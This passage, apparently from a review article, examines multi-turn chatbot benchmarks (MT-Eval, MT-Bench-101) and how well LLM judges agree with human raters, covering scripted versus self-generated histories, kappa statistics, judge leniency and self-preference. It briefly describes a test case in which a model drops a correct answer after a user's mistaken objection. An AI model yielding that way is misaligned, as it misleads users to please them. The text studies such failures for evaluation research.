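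There is some reason to expect such a bias. For the single-message version of refinement, GPT-4 condensed the six instructions into one and dropped any that later instructions overrode. If the judge graded the reply against this condensed instruction, it couldn't make the mistake it made with the ten-word sentence. Having the same students rate 60 single-message replies would have helped settle this.

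Kwan and colleagues also read 200 replies from five of the better models, choosing those whose scores differed most between the two versions. They attributed 99 to ignored instructions, 96 to errors carried over from earlier turns, and only five (2.5%) to bad grading. That 2.5% doesn't estimate how often GPT-4 graded wrongly, because a quarter of the replies came from recollection, which GPT-4 didn't grade. The selection also favoured replies with low scores in conversation, so it would rarely have included bad replies that GPT-4 had scored too high.

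### Thirteen tasks and the lowest score

*MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ratings of whole sessions. It divides the ability to hold a conversation into perceptivity (understanding the context), adaptability (responding well to feedback and new requirements) and interactivity (taking the initiative). These three broad abilities break down into seven narrower ones and 13 tasks.

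| Ability | Tasks | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Using details from earlier turns | 80 |
| Understanding | Working out what "it" or "these" refers to; applying an instruction to material that arrives later | 302 |
| Resisting interference | Following a change of topic; telling similar-looking questions apart | 230 |
| Rephrasing | Changing the content of the last reply; changing its format | 210 |
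| Reflection | Correcting a mistake; keeping a right answer when the user wrongly objects | 150 |
| Reasoning | Maths problems; other reasoning problems | 179 |
| Questioning | Asking for missing information; asking questions that keep the user interested | 237 |

GPT-4 generated more than 1,000 conversations for each MT-Bench-101 task. Five annotators screened them, and the researchers kept only those that all five considered good. That left 1,388 conversations with 4,208 turns in total. They average about three turns each, less than half the MT-Eval average.

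The tested model writes each reply after a reference history that contains none of its own earlier replies. GPT-4 reads the history and grades only the latest reply, using a scoring guide for the task. In the self-affirmation task, for example, the user objects to a correct answer. A model scores 1 to 3 if it changes its answer without good reason, 4 to 6 if it defends the answer weakly, 7 to 9 if it defends it well, and 10 if the defence is excellent.

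In one such session, the assistant said that Novak Djokovic won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open, and the user said they thought it was Dominic Thiem. The tested model apologised and told the user they were right, but then said that Thiem had not won and repeated that Djokovic had. GPT-4 gave this reply 1 out of 10. A low score is reasonable under the guide because the reply contradicts itself, but a user who only wanted the winner's name still got it. The guides measure whether the model showed a particular ability, and a user's satisfaction may depend on other things.

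A session's score is its lowest turn score. If four replies get 9, 9, 3 and 8, the session gets 3 rather than the mean of 7.25. Bai and colleagues argue that a single failed reply can spoil a whole conversation when its turns depend on one another. They also wanted to stop models from raising their scores by copying patterns from the reference history.

Scoring a session by its lowest-scoring reply makes sense for the tenant's letter to her landlord, since one false statement about the law could cost her the deposit however good the other replies were. But a chatbot gets no credit for recovering from a poor reply. If the first draft leaves out her six years in the flat and a second draft adds them after she complains, the session is still scored on the first draft. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* found that late turns counted for more in people's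 ratings of a session, which the minimum also doesn't account for. A developer who improved three replies out of four would see no change in the score if the fourth stayed at 3 and was still the lowest.

The minimum also makes long sessions look worse when the judge's scores are noisy. Suppose every reply deserves an 8, but the judge gives it a 6 one time in five. The mean score averages 7.6 for sessions of any length, while the lowest score averages 7.28 over two turns and 6.82 over four. Bai and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0.6, which lets a model's output vary between runs, so some such noise is likely.

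For some tasks, the minimum and the mean give a session the same score. In six of the 13 tasks, the model doesn't answer the first message, which leaves 3,615 replies to grade in all. The 150 sessions on self-correction and self-affirmation have two turns each, so only one reply is graded, and its score is both the minimum and the mean.

### 87% agreement on an unstated definition

For the human check, Bai and colleagues randomly sampled 100 sessions and had five experts rate the overall quality of each from 1 to 10, based on whether the replies met the task's requirements. The experts' majority vote became the human label. Agreement was 87% between GPT-4 and the experts and 80% among the experts.

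Bai and colleagues say they used MT-Bench's definition of agreement. But MT-Bench's voters had only three options, so it was clear what counted as the same verdict. With ten options, a match could mean the same number, a number within one point, or the same band of the scoring guide. A 7 and a 9 would match only under the last definition, since both fall in the 7-to-9 band. The researchers don't say which definition they used, or how they handled ratings with no majority, such as 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8.

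They did report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance when there are more than two raters. It estimates chance agreement by squaring the share of all ratings that fell on each score and adding up the squares. The chance agreement implied by the two published statistics can be calculated from the formula for kappa.

| Comparison | Agreement rate | Fleiss' kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
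| Experts with one another | 80% | 0.672 | 39% |
| GPT-4 with each expert, averaged | – | 0.681 | – |
| GPT-4 with the experts' majority | 87% | 0.699 | 57% |

If the experts had used all ten scores equally often, chance agreement would have been 10%. The actual figure was 39%, about what they would get by spreading their ratings evenly over two or three options. Either most of the ratings fell on a few scores, or the researchers grouped the scores into bands before comparing them. In both cases, 80% agreement is easier to reach than it would be with ratings spread evenly over ten scores.

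Chance agreement also differs surprisingly widely between the two comparisons, given that both cover the same 100 sessions. If it was 39% for GPT-4 as well, a kappa of 0.699 would correspond to agreement of about 82%, not 87%. Majority labels may fall on fewer scores than individual ratings do, which would explain part of the difference. The researchers may also have used different definitions of a match for the agreement rate and kappa.

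By kappa, GPT-4 agreed with an individual expert about as well as the experts agreed with one another (0.681 against 0.672). The 87% agreement seems to come from comparing GPT-4 with the majority, which is easier to agree with than another individual. Its seven-point lead over the experts therefore isn't good evidence that it rated the sessions better than they did.

An individual expert would also match the majority more than 80% of the time. For example, if the five experts were unanimous on two thirds of the sessions and split three to two on the rest, two randomly chosen experts would agree 80% of the time, but the average expert would match the majority 87% of the time. If they were unanimous on half the sessions and split four to one on the other half, two experts would still agree 80% of the time, but the average expert would match the majority 90% of the time.

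Those figures slightly overstate the experts' agreement, since each expert's own vote counts toward the majority. Comparing each expert with the majority of the other four, with half credit for ties, lowers the 87% to 77% and leaves the 90% unchanged. GPT-4's 87% lies between 77% and 90%, so it did about as well as a typical expert.

### What the guides and the minimum added

Agreement with the experts fell to 77% when GPT-4 graded without the scoring guides, and to 75% when the session score was the mean instead of the minimum. Bai and colleagues take this as support for using the guides and the minimum.

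The guides probably help, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The ten-point fall is a net loss of ten matches between the judge and the experts in 100 sessions. That would be unlikely to be luck if removing the guides had only broken matches, but luck would be a plausible explanation if it had broken 20 and created ten new ones. Also, if the experts read the guides before rating, a judge without them was applying different standards, and the lower agreement would be weak evidence about which scores a user would share.

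The comparison between the minimum and the mean depends on how a match was defined, and that definition is missing. The minimum is always a whole number, like the experts' ratings, while the mean is often a fraction such as 7.25. If a match meant the same number, a fractional mean could match only after rounding, and even rounded means would rarely reach the ends of the scale. Correlating both the minimum and the mean with the experts' ratings would have avoided this problem. The experts were also told to check whether the replies met the task's requirements, which may have encouraged them to mark a session down for a single failure. People asked how satisfied they were might have given ratings closer to the mean.

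The sample is small for a benchmark with 13 tasks. With 87% agreement on 100 sessions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 92%. Each task has fewer than eight sessions on average, and a random sample would include only about five on self-affirmation. Even if GPT-4 matched the experts on all five, its true agreement rate on that task could be as low as about one half. The check gives some support to the overall scores but almost none to the separate task scores, which are the main reason to use MT-Bench-101 instead of a simpler benchmark.

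### GPT-4 as writer, judge and winner

GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench-101's conversations, graded the replies, and came first among the 21 tested models. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that judges can give their own answers higher scores. To test for this, they had Alibaba's open model Qwen-72B-Chat grade the top five models, and it ranked them in the same order. They conclude that this bias is minor in their benchmark.

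The scores below are useful now only for comparing the two judges, since the models are long out of date.

| Model | Overall, GPT-4 as judge | Overall, Qwen as judge | Maths, GPT-4 as judge | Maths, Qwen as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.86 | 8.75 | 7.15 | 8.25 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 8.10 | 8.60 | 4.07 | 7.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.99 | 8.49 | 4.48 | 7.34 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 7.82 | 8.40 | 3.50 | 7.47 |
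| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.38 | 8.32 | 4.19 | 7.10 |

The matching order is evidence that GPT-4 didn't come first just because it was the judge. But its lead over Yi-34B-Chat was 0.76 points when it graded itself and 0.15 when Qwen did. Much of that difference is because Qwen's scores are closer together. Still, GPT-4's lead was about half of the gap between first and fifth place under its own grading and about a third under Qwen's, which is compatible with some self-preference. The test also covered only five of the 21 models, and GPT-4's own grades had determined which five.

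The judges agreed much less about maths. Both put GPT-4 first, but they disagreed on the order of four of the six pairs among the other four models. GPT-4 placed Qwen-14B-Chat last of the five, while the Qwen judge placed it third. The Qwen judge could have favoured a related model, or the difference could be noise.

They also disagreed about the quality of the maths replies. The scoring guide gives 7 to 9 points for correct answers with most of the reasoning, 4 to 6 for partly correct answers, and 1 to 3 for wrong ones. Yi-34B-Chat's average of 4.07 from one judge suggests that its answers were mostly wrong or only partly correct, while its 7.77 from the other suggests that they were mostly correct. The judges were also supposed to check each answer against a reference solution, so such a large difference is surprising. The experts' ratings could in principle show which judge was closer,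 but a random sample of 100 sessions would include only about eight on maths, and Bai and colleagues report only the experts' agreement with GPT-4.

Replacing the judge also doesn't change the reference histories, whose replies GPT-4 wrote and people then screened. When tested, GPT-4 therefore continues conversations in its own style, while every other model has to continue from GPT-4's replies. This may have given GPT-4 an advantage, which Qwen's grades would also include because both judges graded replies to the same histories.

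## Scripted histories and the conversations models have on their own

MT-Eval's main results use self-generated histories and MT-Bench-101's use reference histories, but the user didn't react to what the model said in either benchmark. The choice of history can change a model's score by almost four points out of ten, and it also determines what kind of conversation the human raters and the judge graded.

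### One riddle, three conversations

One of MT-Eval's follow-up sessions opens with a riddle from MT-Bench about why Thomas, who is very healthy, has to go to the hospital every day. The user then asks why the question is interesting, whether Thomas might be having therapy, and what signs would point to that. In the last message, the user picks out two items, a walking aid and chronic pain, from "the list you provided".

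If a chatbot answers the riddle by saying that Thomas is a doctor, the next turn depends on how the benchmark produces the rest of the conversation.

| Method | Earlier assistant replies | Next user message | Where used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted user, self-generated history | The tested model's | Fixed in advance | MT-Bench, MT-Eval's main results |
| Scripted user, reference history | The benchmark's | Fixed in advance | MT-Bench-101 |
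| Reacting user | The tested model's | Depends on the model's replies | Tests with people or simulated users |

With a scripted user and a self-generated history, the user asks about therapy regardless of the doctor. If the chatbot later describes the signs of therapy in a paragraph that never mentions a walking aid, the user's last message refers to a list the chatbot never wrote. This set-up can show whether a model stays consistent with its own earlier answers, but a low score may be due to the script. Such mismatches are likely in MT-Eval's follow-up sessions. Kwan and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to draft follow-up questions that nobody could understand without reading the assistant's earlier response, but the tested models then wrote different responses.

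With a reference history, the list is always there and every model answers the same message in the same context. But the test covers only how a model continues someone else's conversation. The chatbot that said "doctor" is graded on how it discusses a therapy theory it might never have raised, and if it makes a mistake in one reply, the history it sees at the next turn doesn't include that mistake.

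A user who reacts would probably accept the doctor answer, and the session might end there. Only testing with a user who reacts shows how a model's replies affect the rest of the conversation, including whether a clarifying question gets a useful answer. But two models tested this way don't face the same test. Another language model also usually plays the user, which brings its own problems.

Li and colleagues' survey, *Beyond Single-Turn*, calls an evaluation static if the model's reply has no effect on later turns and interactive if it does. It puts most of the MT-Bench family in the static group. MT-Bench's user messages are fixed, but its conversation history isn't, because it includes the model's own first reply. *One Battle After Another* (2025) distinguishes fixed transcripts from fixed user questions, which is more useful here because the two fail in different ways.

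### The case for reference histories

Bai and colleagues say they use reference histories in MT-Bench-101 for coherence and fairness. Later turns depend on earlier ones, especially in tasks where the assistant has to ask questions, and every model is graded on its latest reply to an identical history. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of spoken conversation, also uses fixed histories, because the later recorded user messages and the grading criteria may stop making sense if a model's first reply strays from the reference transcript.

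Scripted questions fairly often stop making sense when a system's own answers replace the reference answers. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, studied systems that answer a series of questions about a passage. They took 100 scripted conversations, replaced the reference answers with the best system's, and found that 23% of the questions became invalid. In one conversation, the system failed to name a band's first song, and the next scripted question was "How did it fare?" In another, the user asked about a mumps diagnosis that the system had never mentioned.

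But reference histories also raise scores. In several MT-Bench-101 tasks, models did better as the conversation went on. Bai and colleagues call this improvement illusory and attribute it to the model copying the pattern it sees. In one session, the user asks for sentences to be turned into polite requests and supplies them one at a time, so by the second sentence the history already contains a correct example.

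To check this, they ran ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, on two of the tasks with both kinds of history. In this small test, its scores rose over the turns with the reference history and gradually fell with its own. Using the lowest score in each session as the session's score limits the benefit of the reference history, because early replies still count and the model had less to copy when it wrote them.

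Bai and colleagues treat the errors that build up in a self-generated history as another reason to avoid using one. Leaving out those errors is defensible when comparing narrow skills, but it's a serious omission when predicting how people would rate a chatbot's conversations, because users would encounter them too.

### The same models with two histories

Kwan and colleagues compared the two kinds of history on more models. The clearest results come from the 28 recollection sessions with a standing instruction, because a program scored them and the judge can't have caused any difference. These sessions have 280 turns in total, so the published scores can be converted back into counts.

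| Model | Self-generated history | Reference history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.71 (272 of 280) | 9.89 (277 of 280) |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 (147) | 7.29 (204) |
| Vicuna-13B | 4.64 (130) | 7.32 (205) |
| Qwen-14B | 4.43 (124) | 7.00 (196) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.21 (90) | 7.11 (199) |

With their own histories, the four open models are about two points apart, and Mixtral is clearly last. With reference histories, the gap is 0.3 points, or nine replies out of 280, and the order changes. Mixtral moves up to third and Vicuna moves from second to first, though differences this small could easily be due to chance.

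The session with the comma ban and the *Mona Lisa* question shows how this can happen. Mixtral, Vicuna and Qwen all began their answers with "Yes" and a comma. In a self-generated history, that comma remains in the context for the rest of the session, whereas a reference history has no commas in any earlier reply.

The effect was smaller in the sessions that GPT-4 graded. On refinement, the open models gained 0.4 to 0.84 points. On expansion, where the turns are separate tasks, no model gained as much as 0.2 points.

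Kwan and colleagues suggest that a reference history helps models by stopping early errors from spreading and by supplying good examples to imitate. They take GPT-4's tiny gain as confirmation of the first explanation, since GPT-4 makes few errors. But the reference replies were GPT-4 outputs that people had checked, so GPT-4 was continuing from much the same text in both conditions. It also had almost no room to improve.

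Another of their experiments separates the two causes better. Models did the document-sorting task after a history of already sorted documents, whose labels were either correct or random. Mixtral got 88% right with no history, 95% after correct labels and 57% after random ones. Vicuna got 75%, 81% and 45%, and with random labels its accuracy fell from 62% at the fifth turn to 28% at the tenth. For all four open models, random labels lowered accuracy more than correct labels raised it. However, nearly all random labels are wrong, so these histories were much worse than most models would produce themselves.

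The 200 replies that the researchers picked for their large score differences support the same conclusion, since errors from earlier turns had misled the model in almost half of them. In many refinement sessions, the model picked the wrong paragraph at the first turn and applied each new instruction to it, so its scores stayed low. In most of the other replies, the model ignored an instruction. Some of these failures probably have a similar cause, since a model that has already broken an instruction may copy its own mistake.

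### Errors that stay in the conversation

Later work found the same problem in stronger models. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split 600 tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model got the whole task at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message preserved 95% of the original score, so splitting the tasks lost little information. The models tended to attempt a full answer too early and then rely on it even when it was wrong.

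Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute Laban and Hayashi's explanation that models get lost because they are unreliable. They blame the models' failure to work out what the user means. If either explanation is right, a benchmark that supplies good earlier replies would miss much of the problem.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a model's own words more directly in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations of this kind from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. On tasks with a right answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes (50.9%), while 195 of 1,329 successes became failures (14.7%). The overall success rate rose from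 69% to about 75%. Padding the replacement text to the original length made almost no difference on a smaller sample, so shorter histories don't explain the result.

Some of those verdicts would probably have changed on a plain rerun. When the researchers repeated 60 edits of single replies three times each, the kind of effect varied for 17 of them. The average also combines opposite effects. Removing the earlier replies helped a lot with writing commands for other software but hurt with writing code, perhaps because a half-finished program is worth keeping.

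This sensitivity makes self-generated histories a noisy way to test a model. Laban and Hayashi ran GPT-4o repeatedly on the same tasks with its randomness setting at zero. When it got the whole task at once, its good and bad runs were about 3 points apart on a 100-point scale. In conversation the gap was about 30 points, even with the simulated user's randomness also at zero, because a small early difference can change the rest of the conversation. A reference history removes this source of noise, which is an advantage when the budget allows only one run per session.

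### Scripts against users who react

*Ditch the Gold Standard* offers the most direct comparison between scripted tests and conversations with real people. Crowdworkers held 1,446 conversations with four question-answering systems, and annotators marked the answers right or wrong. The scripted tests scored the same systems by word overlap with reference answers.

With reference histories, a system called GraphFlow scored 64.9 and a simpler one based on BERT, an early language model, scored 63.2. But people judged the BERT system correct more often, 82.6% of the time compared with 81.0% for GraphFlow. With self-generated histories, the scripted test ranked all four systems in the same order as people did, despite the invalid questions. On individual passages, however, every automatic method agreed with people less than 70% of the time about which of two systems was better.

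The reversal came from questions that the passage could not answer. On answerable questions, people also rated GraphFlow higher, 83.2% to 75.9%. But unanswerable questions made up 34.6% of those they asked the BERT system, compared with 20.6% for GraphFlow, and the BERT system was good at recognising them. Li, Gao and colleagues think that GraphFlow gave people more to follow up because it attempted more answers. Each system's behaviour had changed the questions it got, while in the script the share of unanswerable questions was the same for both. These systems are long out of date and the 1.6-point difference is small, but the same effect could occur with newer models.

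*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on conversations in which the user's requirements change. In one, a beginner's spreadsheet for tracking stock grows into a large software project, and the user then asks for a plan to finish it within a couple of months. A good reply rejects the timetable. On 200 matched cases, the pass rate was 32.5% with a fixed history, 35.0% with replayed user messages and 36.5% with a simulated user who reacted to the model's replies.

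Those averages are close, but individual verdicts depended heavily on which model had written the history. Chen and colleagues chose cases that one model had passed and another had failed. The failing model passed 62.5% of the time when it continued from the passing model's conversation, and the passing model failed 60.4% of the time when it continued from the failing model's. When models continued from their own earlier conversations, the verdicts never changed. The rates would be lower on ordinary cases, since the researchers picked pairs with different results, but a model's score evidently depends partly on whether the model that wrote the history passed or failed.

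Scripts work better when each turn can be handled separately. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, compared scripted and live simulated conversations between speakers of different languages, with a model interpreting. Only four of 12 comparisons differed significantly, all in favour of the live version, and they conclude that a script captures most of what live simulation measures at much lower cost. With fewer than 90 live conversations per comparison, they could have missed modest differences. Still, Laban and Hayashi also found no drop when they split a translation task over several turns, and scores on MT-Eval's expansion tasks barely changed when the conversation history did. The tenant's letter is different because what belongs in it depends on everything she has said and on what the chatbot asked her.

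### What the raters and the judge had in front of them

*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues that the choice of history is part of the experimental treatment and that researchers must document it. The same applies to studies of agreement between judges and people, because none of the three benchmarks used conversations between the tested model and a user who responded to it.

MT-Bench-101 is the furthest from a conversation that a model has on its own, because its 100 human-rated sessions used reference histories instead of the tested model's earlier replies. GPT-4's 87% agreement with the experts is therefore little evidence of whether it would notice that a chatbot's fifth reply contradicts its second, or that a wrong assumption from the first turn has spoiled the rest. Those errors are common in self-generated histories, but reference histories mostly remove them before the judge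 sees the conversation.

The MT-Bench and MT-Eval ratings cover replies that followed the model's own earlier replies, but the user's messages were written in advance. A scripted message can therefore mention something the model never wrote, such as a list, and it isn't obvious whether a good reply should point this out or play along. People and the judge may agree or disagree about such replies for reasons that would rarely arise with a real user, who would have asked something else.

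The type of history can also change an agreement statistic even when the judge is no better or worse. If reference histories narrow the quality gap between models, as they did on MT-Eval's recollection task, correlations will tend to fall. A fairer test would have the same people rate the same models under both kinds of history and compare the judge's bias in each. If the judge scores replies half a point higher, relative to human ratings, when they follow a reference history, its scores will understate the quality of the model's own conversations compared with the benchmark ones.

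## Doubts since 2024 about what an agreement rate shows

An agreement rate can mislead even when people and the judge grade the same text. The judge's errors may all be in the same direction. A judge that is right about most replies may still rank the chatbots wrongly. The people who rated the replies may also want something different from the people who use the chatbot. Researchers have mostly tested these doubts on single replies. Whole conversations are harder to grade, so the problems are probably at least as serious there.

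### Lenient judges with high agreement rates

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on a task where people rarely disagree. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and 13 judges (11 language models and two simple text-matching rules) marked each answer correct or incorrect against a list of accepted answers. Three people marked a sample of 1,200 answers and matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average. If a judge disagrees with people much more often than that, the extra disagreement almost certainly comes from the judge's errors.

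Nearly all the judges had high agreement rates, but some that agreed with people more than 90% of the time still gave a model a score over 10 percentage points away from its human score. Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa, was a better indicator of such gaps. Only three judges had a pi above 0.8, and their scores stayed within about 5 points of the human scores. Llama-3 8B agreed with people well over 80% of the time but had a pi of just 0.59.

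The errors weren't random. One question asked for five Tudor monarchs, and an answer that said "Edward" instead of "Edward VI" counted as incomplete. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 34% of the incomplete ones. To measure this leniency, Thakur and colleagues assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability *P*, and otherwise calls the answer correct with probability *L*. If people mark a share *s* of a chatbot's answers correct, the judge's score for that chatbot is

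*P* × *s* + (1 − *P*) × *L*

and the judge bias is (1 − *P*) × (*L* − *s*).

For Llama-2 70B, they estimated *P* at 0.66 and *L* at 0.99, so the judge approved almost everything when it was unsure. At those values, the judge gives 93% to a chatbot that people mark correct 90% of the time, and 73% to one that people mark correct 60% of the time. The bias is 3 points for the better chatbot and 13 for the weaker one, although the judge behaves the same way with both. A developer who measured the bias on one chatbot and subtracted it from the other's score would get the wrong corrected score.

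Open-ended answers can produce much larger errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), a small GPT-2 model answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100, and two locally run judges scored each answer three times.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
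| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Judge bias | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The judges were very consistent, yet their scores were far from the human ones. Subtracting 23 points from each of LLaMA-3-8B's scores would remove its average bias but not fix its poor ranking of the answers. Disagreement among the annotators can't explain this, because their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. But both judges are small, and GPT-2's answers look little like those of a current chatbot, so the study is weak evidence about the best judges.

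Stronger judges are lenient too, at least in some fields. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with three experts trained in psychiatry. The models and the experts all rated 10 replies to each of 1,000 people seeking mental-health support, and the models systematically gave higher scores. Their reliability also varied by criterion, which a single agreement figure for the whole task would have hidden. They were reliable on how informative a reply was and how much guidance it gave, less precise on empathy, and partly unreliable on safety and relevance.

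In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues looked for hidden error by grouping each of 54 judges with their three human experts and checking whether the judge's kappa with the experts stood out. Of the 27 judges that passed, most were slightly below the experts' average kappa of 0.801 with one another, and four agreed with the group noticeably more than the experts did. Han and colleagues say this higher agreement could mean either greater reliability or an oversimplified view of the answers.

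These results are the best reply to the criticism about hidden error. Researchers can detect the error if they look for it, and half the judges came close to human experts on a well-defined task. The reply is weaker for conversations, where there is usually no correct answer to compare a judge's verdict with.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on the MT-Bench votes, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The judges' agreement rates were between 79% and 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues put the gap, which was at least 34 points for every judge, down to chance agreement. That can't be the whole explanation. If *p* is the agreement rate and *c* is chance agreement, the formula for kappa implies a gap of

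*p* − kappa = (1 − *p*) × *c* / (1 − *c*).

Correcting for chance lowers an 85% agreement rate by 7.5 points if chance agreement is one third and by 15 points if it is one half. Ties probably explain the rest of the gap between the agreement rates and the kappas. The agreement rates leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappas appear to include them. If the three verdicts are equally common, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, almost exactly GPT-4's rate in 2023 with ties counted.

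Judges' agreement with these votes seems to have improved very little in three years, although judges have improved a lot on other tests. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively better. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had kappas of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. High agreement with the MT-Bench voters is therefore weak evidence that a judge will notice a wrong answer.

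### Right about replies, wrong about chatbots

A lenient judge can still put chatbots in the right order. In the trivia study, Mistral 7B had a pi of 0.66, and a rule that only checked whether an accepted answer appeared in the text had 0.64. Yet their rankings of the nine models had Spearman correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ranking, as good as GPT-4 Turbo's. Thakur and colleagues conclude that such cheap judges may be good enough to find the better model. But the nine models ranged from a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to GPT-4 Turbo, which made much of the ranking easy.

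A judge that agrees with people more often can still be worse at ranking chatbots. Suppose people compare chatbots A and B on 100 requests and prefer A on 55. One judge likes B's style and wrongly gives it ten of A's wins, but makes no other mistakes. It agrees with people on 90% of the requests, yet it ranks B first, 55 to 45. Another judge is careless and gets 40% of the verdicts wrong, equally often whichever chatbot people preferred. It agrees with people on only 60% of the requests, but it ranks A first, 51 to 49.

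| | Wins for A | Wins for B | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55 | 45 | – |
| Judge that likes B's style | 45 | 55 | 90% |
| Careless judge | 51 | 49 | 60% |

The judge with 60% agreement picks the better chatbot, A, even though the judge with 90% agreement picks the wrong one. The 60% judge's errors are random and shrink A's lead from ten points to two, so it would need thousands of requests to show that lead reliably. More requests would not correct the 90% judge, because its errors mostly favor the other chatbot.

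Six errors in B's favour would have reversed the order. In general, if people prefer A on a share *a* of requests, a judge can reverse the order by wrongly favouring B on more than *a* − 0.5 of them. An agreement rate of 85% therefore guarantees the right order only if people prefer one chatbot more than 65% of the time. Few developers comparing two versions of the same product will see a difference that large.

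In *JuStRank*, Gera and colleagues tested how well judges rank systems. They had 48 judges score the answers of 63 systems to 500 difficult requests. Forty of the judges came from prompting ten language models in four ways: to give a score from 0 to 100, to choose one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good", to say whether the answer was good, or to compare it with an answer from an older GPT-4. The other eight were reward models, which are trained to score replies. The researchers combined each judge's scores into a ranking of the systems and compared it with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena.

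The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with the five labels, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83, so it ordered about one pair of systems in twelve differently from people. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. Judges that did better on RewardBench, which tests individual verdicts, weren't always better at ranking systems. How the judge was asked mattered nearly as much as which model was used, and asking for a score or a label generally worked better than asking for a comparison.

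Many judges made the same mistakes about particular systems. Most overrated Athene-70B, and often put it first. People ranked a 2023 version of GPT-4 27th, while its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges whose bias varied more from system to system tended to rank systems less accurately (the correlation with tau was −0.56). Some of this apparent bias may come from the data, because the Arena users voted on different requests from those the judges saw. Gera and colleagues chose requests that resembled the Arena's, but a system could still do relatively better on one set than the other.

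They also found that some judges exaggerate the differences between systems. Where people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. This exaggeration helps identify the better system from a small sample, and more decisive judges did tend to rank systems better. But it misleads a developer who uses the judge's win rate to estimate how many users would prefer the new version.

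*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) gives some mathematical support for using judges. It shows that when answers are either right or wrong, a judge's verdicts contain enough information to rank chatbots correctly if its error rates are the same for every chatbot. In the leniency formula above, for example, a higher human score always means a higher judge score if *P* and *L* are the same for all chatbots.

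This guarantee fails with three or more levels of quality. Suppose people score answers 0, 1 or 2. Chatbot X always gets a 1, while chatbot Y gets a 2 on 55% of requests and a 0 on the rest, for an average of 1.1. A judge that gives a 2 to half of the answers people scored 1, but makes no other errors, gives X an average of 1.5 and Y an average of 1.1. It reverses their order even though its error rates are the same for both chatbots. Since most judges of conversations use scales of five or ten points, constant error rates don't guarantee that their rankings are correct. The shared mistakes in *JuStRank* also suggest that error rates often aren't constant.

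Combining judges doesn't necessarily improve agreement with people. A majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges ordered four of the 36 pairs of chatbots differently from people, compared with two for each of the best single judges. The cheaper judges, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite, agreed with people better than the two larger Anthropic models did. Han and Kim caution that rankings of only nine chatbots can't show whether the judges' errors were systematic or random.

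In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers validate judges under conditions quite unlike those of model development. They therefore re-examined judges on pairs of systems closer in ability.

### Readers, experts and users

The studies above treat human ratings as the standard, but the raters usually had no stake in the answer. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) distinguish the first-person view of someone who used a model from the third-party view of someone who only sees the result. They also distinguish quality, such as accuracy, from preference, such as enjoyment; for example, a reader can recognise that a story is well written and still not like it.

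Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 records of people using four language models for conversation, question answering, crosswords, summaries and metaphors. In the conversations, users rated the replies and said whether they would talk to the system again. In the metaphor task, the writers reported how satisfied they were, and outside readers rated how apt the metaphors were. Models that did better in ordinary tests weren't always better to use, and in some cases the model with the worst test results did as well as the others or better when people worked with it. The study used models from before ChatGPT and didn't test judges, but its result applies to any judge whose only evidence of accuracy is agreement with outside readers.

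First-person ratings aren't always the better standard. The tenant can say whether the letter sounds like her, but she may miss a legal error that an expert would notice. Developers need users' ratings to predict satisfaction and experts' ratings to prevent bad advice, and a judge could agree well with one group and badly with the other.

*MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) allows a comparison of judges, experts and users on the same methods. It introduced a way of writing supportive replies to people who post about their distress online, and compared it with two earlier methods, MentalAgora and ES-VR, and with a plain prompt that included the person's earlier posts. Three judges chose between MindTailor and each alternative for 798 Reddit posts. Five raters with graduate training in psychology ranked all four replies to 100 of those posts. Separately, 50 people described their own troubles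 and ranked the replies they received.

| | Plain prompt | MentalAgora | ES-VR |
|---|---|---|---|
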